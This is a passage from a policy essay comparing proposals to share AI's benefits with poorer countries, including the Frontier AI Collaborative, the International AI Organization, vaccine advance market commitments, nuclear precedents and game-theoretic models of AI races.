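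The 2020 study contains a number that later writers could easily cite, as the July 2023 proposal for a Frontier AI Collaborative does. Writers can quote it without engaging with the research behind it, so the citation alone is weak evidence that the two traditions had merged.

### How far the goals have come

The United Nations can now assess progress on 139 of the 169 targets. In 2026 it rated 15% of these as met or on track and 21% as making moderate progress. It found that 32% were making only marginal progress, 17% had stalled, and 15% were worse than in 2015. These figures can't show whether AI has helped, because wars, debt and the pandemic affected the same targets over the same years.

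A shortage of money is a large part of the problem. Official aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and the United States accounted for three-quarters of the decline. Donors gave $174.3 billion, or 0.26% of their combined national income, which is close to the share they gave in 2003, when Wade proposed his fund.

The UN estimates that developing countries need about $4 trillion more each year to reach the goals. The $488 billion payment in O'Keefe and colleagues' example would be nearly three times all official aid in 2025, but would cover only about an eighth of that gap, or a little under a fifth after adjusting the payment for inflation since 2010.

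## The Frontier AI Collaborative, July 2023

In the SDGs, states promised poorer countries access to technology but did not settle who would pay for it. In July 2023 Ho and colleagues proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative, an organisation that would buy AI on those countries' behalf. It was meant to bring useful systems to people whom AI companies served badly, which is a development aim, and to make the race to build powerful AI less dangerous, which had been Bostrom's reason for sharing the benefits. Both aims appear more plainly in this proposal than in any earlier one.

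"International Institutions for Advanced AI" described four bodies, one of which was the Collaborative. The others were a Commission on Frontier AI to build scientific consensus, an Advanced AI Governance Organization to set safety standards and perhaps monitor compliance, and an AI Safety Project for joint technical research.

### A buyer for people the market misses

Ho and colleagues give three reasons why private firms might serve poorer societies badly. The firms' systems may work poorly in local languages or reflect the wrong values. Their prices may be too high. They may also refuse outsiders deep access to a model for fear that a rival will imitate it, which would prevent people from building useful things that earn the firm nothing. A recent example of such imitation was Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained in March 2023 on answers from one of OpenAI's models.

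The Collaborative would be an international partnership between governments and companies, and it would work roughly like this:

1. Member states and development programmes pool their money.
2. The Collaborative finds out what people need from their governments, local businesses and charities.
3. It buys access to existing systems from frontier developers, or pays them to develop more suitable ones.
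4. It offers the systems at prices that people in poorer countries can afford.
5. It pays for training and infrastructure so that people can use them.

The Collaborative could also build its own frontier models, but this would be expensive, so buying from industry was the more realistic option. Ho and colleagues cite a news report on Anthropic's four-year, $5 billion plan to compete with OpenAI, and costs have risen a lot since.

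The Collaborative would pay an AI company as a supplier, whereas the Windfall Clause requires the company to pay money out. Nobody would have to hold a rich company to an old promise, so Leike's worry about a trillion-dollar legal defence would not apply. But the Collaborative would need willing donors year after year, an arrangement that had gone badly for the Digital Solidarity Fund, and Ho and colleagues suggest neither a budget nor a rule for dividing the cost.

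### Access as a reward

The second purpose is more speculative, as Ho and colleagues say themselves. A country might get access to the Collaborative's technology in return for joining a governance regime, for instance by regulating AI more strictly or limiting its military use. (A proposal published the following month made this kind of trade its central mechanism.)

A neutral coalition with powerful AI of its own might also make a race between states less intense. The reasoning is the same as in Bostrom's race, except that states would get access to the coalition's systems rather than a share of the profits.

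The coalition could also use its systems defensively, to repair security flaws in power grids and other critical infrastructure, detect disinformation campaigns, or give experts a head start in studying threats that other AI systems would soon pose.

In a table that matches tasks to goals, Ho and colleagues answer "yes" to whether distributing AI would spread beneficial technology, but only "maybe" to whether it would reduce geopolitical risk.

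The two purposes would also favour different recipients. A development agency would start with the poorest people, who mostly need cheap systems adapted to their circumstances. A body trying to prevent a race would start with states that could plausibly join one, and those states would want the most capable systems available. With a limited budget, the Collaborative would have to choose between these groups. It would also have to decide whether to give access to a poor country whose government rejected the safety rules. Refusing would preserve the incentive to accept the rules, but it would punish people who had no say in the decision.

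### What a vaccine commitment would look like for AI

The Collaborative was modelled partly on Gavi, which brings together governments, UN agencies, companies and charities to buy vaccines for poorer countries. In the 2000s, pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes severe pneumonia, was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. A vaccine already existed, but Gavi's *What is an Advance Market Commitment* (2020) explains that its makers had tailored it to the developed world. AI that works best in English has a similar problem.

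*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes why firms were slow to make something better. A firm has to pay for research and a factory before it negotiates a price. Buyers can then push the price down towards the cost of producing one more dose, and the firm never recovers its investment. Expecting this, the firm builds too small a factory or none at all. Economists call this the hold-up problem. In an advance market commitment, donors address it by promising a subsidy before the firm invests.

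In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Firms then competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price per dose. Each firm received a share of the fund equal to the share of total need it promised to supply, paid as a top-up on the first doses it sold. The table compares those terms with a hypothetical commitment for an AI service, such as a health assistant in neglected languages.

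| | Pneumococcal vaccine | Invented AI service |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the fund | $1.5 billion | $500 million |
| Projected yearly need | 200 million doses | 100 million users |
| Maximum price | $3.50 per dose | $6 per user per year |
| One firm's promise | 30 million doses a year | 30 million users a year |
| That firm's share of the fund | 15%, or $225 million | 30%, or $150 million |

Suppose it costs the AI firm $6 a year to serve each user, and $120 million upfront to adapt and test the system. At the maximum price, the firm would cover its running costs but never recover the $120 million. The fund adds $5 to each of the first 30 million yearly subscriptions, so the firm collects $150 million from the fund and ends up $30 million ahead.

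If the fund paid $5 for every subscription regardless of promised capacity, a lone supplier with only 10 million users a year would collect the entire $500 million within ten years. Under the vaccine rule, which links payment to promised capacity, it would get $50 million.

Serving 100 million people for ten years at $6 per person per year would cost $6 billion, twelve times as much as the fund itself. Donors or recipient governments would have to provide that money too.

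By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the new vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues estimate that it saved 700,000 lives. All three had helped to design the scheme, but they admit that nobody knows what would have happened without it. Their best evidence is a comparison with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus vaccine coverage did. This is encouraging, but it compares only two vaccines.

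The donors may have paid too much. The Pharma Letter's *Gavi pneumonia vaccine pledge wins qualified support from MSF* (2020) notes that most of the subsidy went to Pfizer and GlaxoSmithKline, whose vaccines were already close to market in 2009. Both firms kept supplying when the price fell to $2.90, so Kremer and colleagues think at least one would probably have accepted less from the start. But they argue that offering too little is the worse mistake. They estimate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk that the firms would refuse. This defence would be weaker for AI, because lacking access to a chatbot rarely leads to a child's death.

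AI also changes much faster than a vaccine. If the firm's running costs halved every year, they would fall from $6 per user to 75 cents by the fourth year. A firm that still charged $6 would make about $158 million from its 30 million users that year, more than its whole share of the fund. Its users might also be stuck with an outdated system. Shorter contracts would fix both problems, but they would let buyers renegotiate soon after the firm had invested, which would bring back the hold-up problem. A better contract might lower the maximum price on a fixed schedule and require regular upgrades.

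Pooled buying can lower prices even without an advance commitment. In November 2025 Gavi and UNICEF agreed on a lower price for a malaria vaccine. UNICEF USA's *Gavi and UNICEF announce equitable pricing deal for malaria vaccine* (2025) reports expected savings of up to $90 million, enough for about 30 million more doses. The Collaborative could bargain with AI companies in the same way if it bought for dozens of countries.

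Gavi required countries to be giving 70% of their children the routine vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough before they could get the pneumococcal vaccine. This kept expensive doses away from health systems that couldn't deliver them, but it also made the countries furthest behind wait. A Collaborative might require working internet connections in schools or clinics, which would have the same effect.

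The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which Ho and colleagues also cite, has pooled money from governments and private donors since 2002 and made grants to programmes that countries largely plan themselves. Its grants can pay for health workers and laboratories as well as medicines. Gavi's vaccine commitment shows how a Collaborative might deal with suppliers. The Global Fund is a better guide to how a Collaborative might pay for everything else people need before AI is useful to them.

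### Lessons from nuclear fuel

Ho and colleagues took two further models from nuclear policy, where the aim was to share a technology without spreading weapons. Most nuclear power plants run on low-enriched uranium. The enrichment facilities that produce it can also make material for bombs, so other governments would prefer that fewer countries built such facilities. A country that trusts its foreign suppliers has less reason to build its own.

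The IAEA keeps a fuel bank in Kazakhstan for this purpose. Rauf (2015) describes a planned stock of about 90 tonnes, enough for roughly three reactor reloads. In 2006 the investor Warren Buffett offered $50 million towards it if others gave $100 million. The first uranium arrived thirteen years later, in 2019. An AI system chosen at the start of a process that long would be out of date by the end.

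The IAEA will supply fuel from the bank only when exceptional circumstances have cut off a country's supply and it can't buy fuel elsewhere. The country must have accepted the agency's inspections and have no unresolved problems with them. It must pay the full cost of restocking the bank, and it may not enrich the fuel further or pass it on unless the agency agrees. The bank therefore offers countries that already have reactors security of supply but no subsidy, which fits the Collaborative's second purpose much better than its first.

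Many of the intended beneficiaries were suspicious. *An Uncertain Future for International Fuel Banks* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2010) reported that developing states had refused to let the IAEA even consider the proposals. India reportedly led the opposition, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Critics suspected that the real aim was to discourage developing states from developing their own nuclear technology. When the IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010, it stressed that countries would remain free to make their own fuel.

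A Collaborative could expect the same suspicion. Dennis and colleagues treat technological self-determination, meaning a country's ability to develop AI and influence its direction, as a separate motive for benefit sharing. A government with that motive may see cheap access to foreign systems as a way to keep its country dependent.

Some states that might sell uranium to the bank wanted a say over which countries later received it. The IAEA's staff objected, because a reserve that a supplier could block would not reassure anyone. A Collaborative that rented American models running on American chips would have this problem from the start, since the US government already restricts exports of the chips.

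The other nuclear model was far more ambitious. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, written for the US State Department in 1946 by a group that included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed an Atomic Development Authority. The authority would own the world's uranium and thorium supplies and run every plant that could produce material for bombs. Countries could lease "denatured" material, which the group believed was unsuitable for weapons, for their own research and power reactors.

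Public ownership would have made cheating easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out whether it was really for peaceful purposes.

The plan failed within a year. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts how Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented it to the United Nations, made it tougher on the Soviet Union and friendlier to private business. His version removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters and began with a survey of Soviet resources, before the United States gave up anything important. The Soviet Union proposed instead that all atomic weapons be destroyed within three months of a treaty taking effect. That December, ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice blocked it.

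The plan had a technical flaw that better diplomacy could not have fixed. Its scheme for sharing the benefits depended on denaturing the material to make it safe, which Zaidi and Dafoe point out is impossible in the sense the group had in mind.

Zaidi and Dafoe also note that AI differs from early nuclear technology in that private companies lead its development, far more people already use it, and outsiders find it harder to monitor. A modern Authority could not treat every unlicensed computer as a warning sign. The Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe would be one more buyer in a market it did not control, so it could spread AI but could not stop others from doing so.

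### Would it be worth the money?

Ho and colleagues were unsure that the Collaborative would work. Their first doubt was that lack of access to AI may not be what holds poorer societies back. These societies faced basic obstacles. *AI and the Opportunity for Shared Prosperity* (2024) reports that only one in four people in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, the latest figure available when Ho and colleagues wrote.

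The Collaborative would therefore have to help build absorptive capacity through education, infrastructure and support for local businesses. Ho and colleagues fully accept this lesson from the telecentres. But the more of this work the Collaborative did, the more it would resemble existing development agencies, which have decades of experience.

Their second doubt is whether the same money would do more good elsewhere. The vaccine programme sets a high standard. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that, at its initial prices, it bought an additional year of healthy life for $83. At $6 per user, $83 would give about 14 people a year of the hypothetical AI service. To match the vaccine, each would have to gain the equivalent of about 26 days of healthy life from that year. A good medical assistant might achieve this where there are no doctors, but a general chatbot probably wouldn't. The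 $6 also does not include a phone or a data plan.

This comparison is a little unfair, because few programmes are as cost-effective as childhood vaccines, and higher incomes matter as well as health. But it does suggest that a Collaborative should pay for specific services with measurable results before paying for general access to frontier models.

The third doubt concerns dual-use systems. A model that can find security flaws in a power grid to repair them can also find them for an attacker, so the systems most useful for the Collaborative's defensive work would be among the most dangerous to share. Ho and colleagues add that widely used models are hard to protect from imitation, and that thieves might copy a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. A stolen model can be copied indefinitely, while uranium is used up in a reactor.

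Ho and colleagues suggest strictly limiting where the model weights could go and excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. Both precautions would make the Collaborative safer but narrow its benefits. They conclude that it may be a viable way to spread benefits, but question whether it could compete with other development programmes. They are also uncertain about its second purpose, which requires technology that is powerful enough to affect international stability but that members can still control.

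### Open-weight models and the case for a buyer

Since 2023 AI has spread widely without a Collaborative. One reason is the growth of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. In a 2025 summary of their report, Dennis and colleagues wrote that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that the price of using advanced models through developers' servers was falling quickly. Both trends strengthen the objection that markets may spread AI without help. By late 2026 the best open-weight models were only some months behind the best closed ones.

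Obstetric forceps, a much older technology, spread in a similar way. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe how the Chamberlens, a family of London surgeons, invented them in the early 1600s and hid them for more than three generations to protect their business. In 1723 a competitor, the Flemish surgeon Jan Palfijn, published a similar device that he had invented independently. Because he shared his design freely, no public buyer had to negotiate with the Chamberlens, and within a decade forceps were becoming part of standard medical practice.

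Open weights have affected, to different degrees, the three market failures that Ho and colleagues identified. They largely solve the problem of deep access, because a researcher in Nairobi can now study and alter a capable model without asking its developer. They also put downward pressure on prices, since any company with enough chips can offer the same model. They help less with languages that have few speakers. Local developers may adapt an open model, but somebody still has to collect speech and text and test the results, and the customers may be too few or too poor to cover the cost. An advance commitment could still be useful there, as it was for a vaccine that rich countries did not need.

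The basic obstacles have changed much less. Most people in low-income countries were offline in 2022, and most still are. Over the same years, capable AI went from a novelty to something anyone with a connection can use for free. People without a connection still can't use it, which suggests that access to models was not the main problem. Ho and colleagues' first doubt looks stronger now than when they wrote it. A public buyer in 2026 would do better to spend on connections, computing power and local adaptation than on licences for models.

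Governments have meanwhile started their own programmes. Economic Security Project's *The Global Rise of Public AI* (2025) describes states investing in cloud computing, large datasets and general-purpose models. India, for example, subsidises access to AI chips for researchers and start-ups. A national programme gives a country more control than membership of a Collaborative would, but it requires money and engineers that the poorest countries don't have.

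Others can turn to the states that lead in AI. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could later use a recipient's dependence to pressure it. An exporter that wants to win markets from China will also favour countries that are valuable as customers or allies, which leaves out many of the poorest.

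A pooled buyer could help these countries by bargaining for all of them and using several suppliers. Open weights already provide some of the same protection. A country that has downloaded a model can keep using it if a foreign company withdraws its service, much as a country could turn to the fuel bank if its uranium supplier cut it off. However, the country needs chips to run the model, and there is no international reserve of chips.

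Open weights are a more serious problem for the Collaborative's second purpose. Countries gain from membership only if the Collaborative's technology is better than what they can download for free. If open models are six months behind, membership offers a six-month lead, and few governments would accept intrusive rules in return for that. Membership would be worth more if developers stopped releasing their best weights, or if members also received computing power.

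But open weights make the defensive work more urgent. Ho and colleagues expected this work to matter most once many people could train dangerous models. Releasing a capable model's weights has a similar effect, because the developer cannot recall them. Dennis and colleagues think that sharing defensive applications, such as cybersecurity tools, probably carries fewer risks than sharing some other kinds of benefits. A hospital in a low-income country will need those tools as soon as attackers can download a capable model, even if its government has not joined a collaborative.

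## The International AI Organization, August 2023

The Frontier AI Collaborative would have offered countries technology, partly as a reward for accepting safety rules. A month later, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack et al., 2023) proposed relying mainly on a penalty. A new International AI Organization (IAIO) would judge whether countries regulated AI properly, and those that didn't would lose trade. Lewis Ho, Robert Trager and Allison Carnegie worked on both proposals.

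### Certifying states instead of companies

The IAIO would certify states, not firms or AI projects. It would work with national regulators to set minimum standards for civilian AI, which excludes systems that states build for their militaries and intelligence services. It would then check whether each state had written the standards into law and could enforce them.

Trager and colleagues suggest one possible standard, under which states would license any training run that uses more than about a trillion trillion calculations, the firms that carry out such runs, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Licensed data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed firms.

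Under the IAIO, a company would normally deal only with its own government's regulator. This would protect secrets, because international inspectors at a leading AI company could learn how it trains its models. Some states are believed to have used the IAEA to gather nuclear know-how.

The plan also copies a system that works in aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each state oversees its airlines and publishes the results. The agency cannot ground airlines, but if the US aviation regulator finds that a country falls short of the agency's standards, it can ban that country's airlines from operating in the United States. The Financial Action Task Force, which assesses controls on money laundering, works similarly. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they caution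 that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this has prevented.

### Joining and refusing

Take a country whose companies sell software and AI-designed products abroad. If it joins, the process runs as follows:

1. It passes the licensing laws and sets up a regulator, or asks the IAIO to monitor its firms.
2. The IAIO assesses the laws and their enforcement, and issues a certificate.
3. The country bars imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. It may also have to stop exporting specialised chips to them.
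4. Its companies can sell to other members, and it becomes eligible to buy their chips.

Trager and colleagues write in a footnote that certification would probably be necessary but not sufficient for such exports, because governments already restrict chips for other reasons. A country that met every standard could still be unable to buy the hardware.

If a country refuses to join, its companies lose customers for AI-assisted products in every member state. They may also lose their chip suppliers. The pressure to join grows as more large markets become members.

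In the strictest version of the plan, members must write these trade restrictions into their own laws to keep their certificates. This addresses a common weakness of international agreements, where each government waits for another to punish a violator because doing so also harms the punisher. Under the IAIO, the penalty would apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid it. But if one very large market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

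The import rule would be hard to enforce. A customs officer cannot tell which model helped design a car part, and Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods. Open-weight models add another difficulty, because if a country that produced popular ones did not join, the rule would apply to every product built with them, including those made by companies in member states.

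### A single sentence on sharing

In their executive summary, Trager and colleagues recommend that the IAIO or a separate body take on "the international sharing of safe AI technologies" and help spread the benefits widely. They devote one sentence to this and do not specify what members would share, who would pay or which countries would come first. The idea does not appear in their list of recommendations, their outline of the regime or their conclusion. In a footnote, they promise to discuss later how common rules fit with other ways of sharing AI's benefits, but they do not do so in the main text.

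In a short summary in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack hope that the International AI Organization (IAIO) can balance preventing harmful proliferation against spreading the technology's benefits. They designed detailed mechanisms only for preventing proliferation. Almost nothing in the design depends on the goal of spreading benefits, and the standards, certificates and trade restrictions would work the same without it.

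Poorer countries would get help with regulation. The IAIO could monitor their firms, which would spare them the cost of building a technical agency and keeping it up to date. The model is again aviation. After a 2016 audit of the Kyrgyz Republic, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained its officials on site, and France, Britain and Singapore hosted donated courses. Although poorer countries may have few AI companies, similar training would build their ability to supervise them, which is one narrow kind of absorptive capacity.

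### When it pays to join

Leaving aside any safety benefits, a state should join only if the access it gains and the trade losses it avoids are together worth more than the cost of compliance. The table applies this rule to two imaginary countries, using invented yearly figures.

| | Software exporter | Poor country with little AI trade |
|---|---|---|
| Access gained | $30 million | $5 million |
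| Trade losses avoided | $60 million | $1 million |
| Compliance cost with its own regulator | $70 million | $20 million |
| Net gain | $20 million | −$14 million |
| Compliance cost with IAIO monitoring | $40 million | $4 million |
| Net gain | $50 million | $2 million |

A poor country joins only if the IAIO monitors its firms, while an exporting country joins regardless, so Trager and colleagues were right to work on reducing the burden of membership.

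Now suppose members share nothing, so the access is worth zero. With IAIO monitoring, the exporter still gains $20 million a year by joining, because it has so much trade to protect. The poor country would lose $3 million by joining, so it stays out. Sharing therefore matters most to the countries that trade penalties barely affect. Dennis and colleagues suggest tying access to AI's benefits to compliance with safety protocols, which would give such countries a better reason to join.

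The calculation also depends on who else has joined. If the members bought only a quarter of the exporter's AI products, the exporter would avoid $15 million in losses instead of $60 million. With access worth $30 million, it would gain $5 million a year under IAIO monitoring but lose $25 million if it had to run its own regulator.

The exporter also gains nothing new by keeping this trade, since it had the trade before the IAIO existed. If its $30 million of access consists of chips it could already buy, the scheme leaves it $40 million a year worse off than before. Every state may gain from safer AI, as Trager and colleagues would answer, but a small state gets most of this protection whether it joins or not. It could therefore see the IAIO as charging it to keep what it already had.

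### The nuclear bargain

Nuclear policy offers a precedent in which poorer states received an explicit promise in return for restraint. After the Baruch plan failed, governments gave up on common ownership of nuclear technology and turned to this kind of exchange. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for electricity, medicine and farming. The IAEA opened in 1957 with a mandate to promote peaceful nuclear technology and to check that nobody diverted it to weapons.

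The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was a bargain between two groups of states. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. Every other member promised not to acquire any and, under Article III, accepted IAEA inspections, known as safeguards. In Article IV, all members agreed to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses.

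*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft paper on whether a similar exchange could prevent AI races, describes how the promise got into the treaty. The superpowers at first negotiated only about stopping the spread of weapons. Other countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots, and some had leverage because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that they could build a bomb within a decade. The superpowers began revising the text in the second half of 1967 and added the guarantees on peaceful technology. The UN General Assembly approved it in June 1968.

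The scholar Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade. He argues that the United States had not committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons, and points out that it shared technology with some that stayed outside the treaty. Stafford and Trager reply that the promise was essential to winning over the other countries, whatever the United States intended. The link also grew stronger after India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, when most suppliers began to require buyers to join non-proliferation agreements.

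Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager partly credit the treaty and alliances that protect countries without nuclear weapons. But some studies they cite found that states that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, though one of these also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a continuing debate about whether the IAEA system has done more harm than good. The same debate would arise over AI, and would probably be sharper because a single general-purpose model can do both civilian and military work.

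### Access that fell short

Developing countries have complained for decades that they kept their side of the bargain but the suppliers did not. In response to India's test, the main exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and agreed among themselves what to sell and on what terms. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing states, has repeatedly objected at treaty conferences to what it considers undue restrictions on peaceful exports. The IAEA's funding is another grievance, because members must pay for inspections through the agency's regular budget, while its technical aid depends mostly on voluntary contributions.

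In 2008 the suppliers exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from their rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. India thus kept its nuclear weapons and gained much of the access that other countries had given up weapons to obtain.

The suppliers can reasonably point out that Article IV does not oblige any particular country to sell any particular machine, and that some equipment, such as enrichment plants, is dual-use. But this means the two sides of the bargain were never equally enforceable, because nobody can measure the "fullest possible exchange" the way inspectors measure uranium. The SDG technology targets leave suppliers similar freedom through their "mutually agreed terms". A developing country that joined the IAIO would have even less to rely on, because Trager and colleagues' sentence about sharing is weaker than Article IV.

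### How a laggard enters a race

Sharing technology can also make the world more dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to deploy a powerful and risky technology. Bostrom had described such a race informally. In this version, states learn as they go and can choose to wait:

1. Each state is at one of three levels of knowledge, which both can see. After each period, a state that has not reached the top has a fixed chance of moving up one level.
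2. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology. Choosing a more powerful version improves its odds of winning but raises the risk of a disaster, which would hurt both sides. Knowledge makes any given version safer, and at the top level the risk disappears.
3. A disaster costs each state 1. If there is no disaster, the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, the same measure of enmity as in the model of the Windfall Clause.

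States cannot share technology in this model, but the results show what may happen when a lagging state becomes more capable. As a simplified example with a single decision, suppose that enmity is 0.6 and the lagging state expects to lose unless it deploys now.

If it is far behind, deploying might give it a 5% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its expected loss from deploying is 0.10 + (0.85 × 0.6) = 0.61. Its expected loss from waiting is 0.60, so it waits.

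Then someone shares technology that raises the laggard's chance of winning to 30%, while the risk of disaster stays at 10%. The expected loss from deploying falls to 0.10 + (0.60 × 0.6) = 0.46, so the laggard deploys. Sharing the technology has drawn it into the race and created a 10% risk of disaster.

More sharing could reduce the danger again. If the laggard comes to understand the technology as well as the leader does, it might be able to deploy the same version with a 2% risk. Stafford and colleagues find this pattern when enmity is high and even the less advanced technology works fairly well. They compare the laggard to a runner, who gives up when far behind and has little reason to cheat when level with the leader, but who may see cutting a corner as the only way to win when slightly behind.

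Sharing safety research can also backfire, because lowering the risk of disaster can lead states to deploy more powerful versions sooner. In one example, enmity is 0.3 and one state is a level behind the other. If deploying the most powerful available version carries more than about a 20% risk of disaster, both states can hold back unless the laggard catches up, in which case they deploy a weaker, safer version. If the risk is below about 17%, both deploy their most powerful versions immediately.

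Suppose a safety discovery cuts the risk of each attempt from 21% to 16%. With the example's other settings, the overall chance of disaster rises from about 4% to about 17%, even if the states settle on the safest stable behaviour.

Stafford and colleagues think reducing enmity may be more effective than other interventions, and in their model it never increases the danger. They do not conclude that safety researchers should keep their work secret or that outsiders should try to manage the gap between rivals. Their results also depend on the assumption that one successful deployment ends the race. If AI competition has no such endpoint, a lagging state has less reason to gamble.

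### Sharing technology or sharing money

In "The IAEA Solution", Stafford and Trager model a leading state that can share. Research costs money and sometimes produces a useful discovery, but it sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. At a time neither state can predict, a discovery turns out to be transformative AI, which brings lasting benefit to the state that develops it first and lasting harm to the other.

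The two states can avoid a race by making a deal. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader makes a new discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either breaks the deal, both start racing.

In one example, the deal works only if the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it might win. If it is three or more behind, the leader prefers not to share because the laggard is no longer much of a threat. When ordinary AI advances are worth less, a laggard far enough behind may give up, in which case the leader has no need to offer it anything.

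The leader could offer regular payments instead of sharing technology, but the gap would then grow, because the laggard would have stopped its own research and received none of the leader's discoveries. Eventually the leader would be so far ahead that it had no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal at the start. If the leader made a single large payment, the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a continuing reason to honour the deal.

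Leike criticized the Windfall Clause on similar grounds, arguing that whoever promises to pay has the least reason to do so after winning. However, Stafford and Trager also find cases in which payments can prevent a race but shared technology cannot.

The two 2022 models seem to support opposite conclusions about sharing because they rest on different assumptions. In "The IAEA Solution", the laggard gives up the race in return for technology that the leader has already tested and that carries no further risk of accidents, whereas in "Safety Not Guaranteed" nobody has promised anything. Sharing is therefore most dangerous without an enforceable promise. Stafford and Trager find that some deals hold even if the leader cannot see whether the laggard is doing secret research, so perfect monitoring may not be necessary.

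A government can share proceeds from AI with people in any country without handing over dangerous capabilities. The strategic case for sharing the technology itself applies to few countries, because it depends on the recipient being a plausible rival. The leading country has no such reason to share with Malawi, which could not threaten to win the race. Similarly, in the nuclear negotiations, the states closest to building a bomb had the most influence. A bargain designed to prevent a race might therefore give the poorest countries nothing, unless someone included them for other reasons.

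### Would states rather not race?

Later research has mostly focused on what states know and want, and has added little on benefit sharing. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) examines what happens when rivals learn about each other's capabilities. They compete less if they discover that they are far apart, but may cut safety drastically if they discover that they are close. On balance, open information is safer than secrecy, except in races where a small lead almost guarantees victory. This is relevant to the IAIO because it might keep a register of who owns AI chips and where they are.

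*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether winning an AI race is worth the risk. In its illustrative payoffs, two states that cooperate get 5 each and two that race get 1 each. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so racing against a cautious rival is worse than cooperating with it. A state should cooperate if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below two-thirds. On these numbers the main obstacle is distrust, and inspections might do more good than gifts of technology. The conclusion depends on leaders believing that a race endangers even the winner, and many may not.

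Two papers from 2026 continue this argument. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race would make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research, and that officials who fear falling behind might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

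*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes testing any agreement between two blocs by how much a state would improve its chance of winning the AI race by breaking it. The smaller the improvement, the more stable the agreement. The same test can help decide what to share. Software that screens for cancer would hardly change a rival's chances, but advanced chips or training methods, which a country needs to build its own AI, could change them a great deal.

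## What governments agreed and proposed in 2023

Researchers proposed the Frontier AI Collaborative and the IAIO, and no government had to respond to them. Governments and the UN Secretary-General also wrote about the same problems in 2023, and four of their texts contain both warnings about AI and a passage on development.

In May, Guterres's policy brief *A Global Digital Compact* (United Nations, 2023) proposed a worldwide agreement on digital technology. In October, China launched its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a Beijing forum on its overseas infrastructure investment programme, the Belt and Road. Later that month the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs). In November, the governments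 at Britain's AI Safety Summit agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023).

| Text | Issued by | Addressed to | What it asks for on development | Money attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Digital Compact brief | UN Secretary-General | UN member states, companies, international bodies | An agreed percentage of aid for digital projects, and pooled finance | None |
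| Global AI Governance Initiative | China | All countries | Assistance to developing countries with AI and its governance | None |
| Hiroshima code | G7 | Organisations developing the most advanced AI | Priority for AI that addresses climate, health and education | None |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | The signatories themselves | A "welcome" for policies that could help developing countries | None |

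### Aid for development, AI investment for safety

Guterres addressed both traditions' concerns most fully. He noted that 2.7 billion people were still offline, while the United States and China had half of the world's largest data centres and 70% of its AI talent. He also warned that companies were racing to sell AI before anyone had properly assessed the consequences.

He proposed setting aside money for each problem. Member states would spend an agreed percentage of development aid on digital projects, with a focus on training public administrations. They would also consider requiring a minimum percentage of AI investment to go to governance and to alignment, the work of making AI systems act in line with human values. He did not specify either percentage.

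Under these proposals, aid donors would pay for poorer countries' digital services and AI investors would pay for safety. The Windfall Clause was meant to move money from successful AI companies to people in poorer countries, but none of these proposals would do that. The brief covered the concerns behind both windfall pledges and digital development policy, but in separate chapters.

A percentage of aid is also an unreliable source of money. Under a 5% target, digital projects would have received about $8.7 billion in 2025, compared with about $11.3 billion if aid had not fallen so sharply that year. Donors could also reach 5% without giving any more aid, by moving money to digital projects from others, such as clinics.

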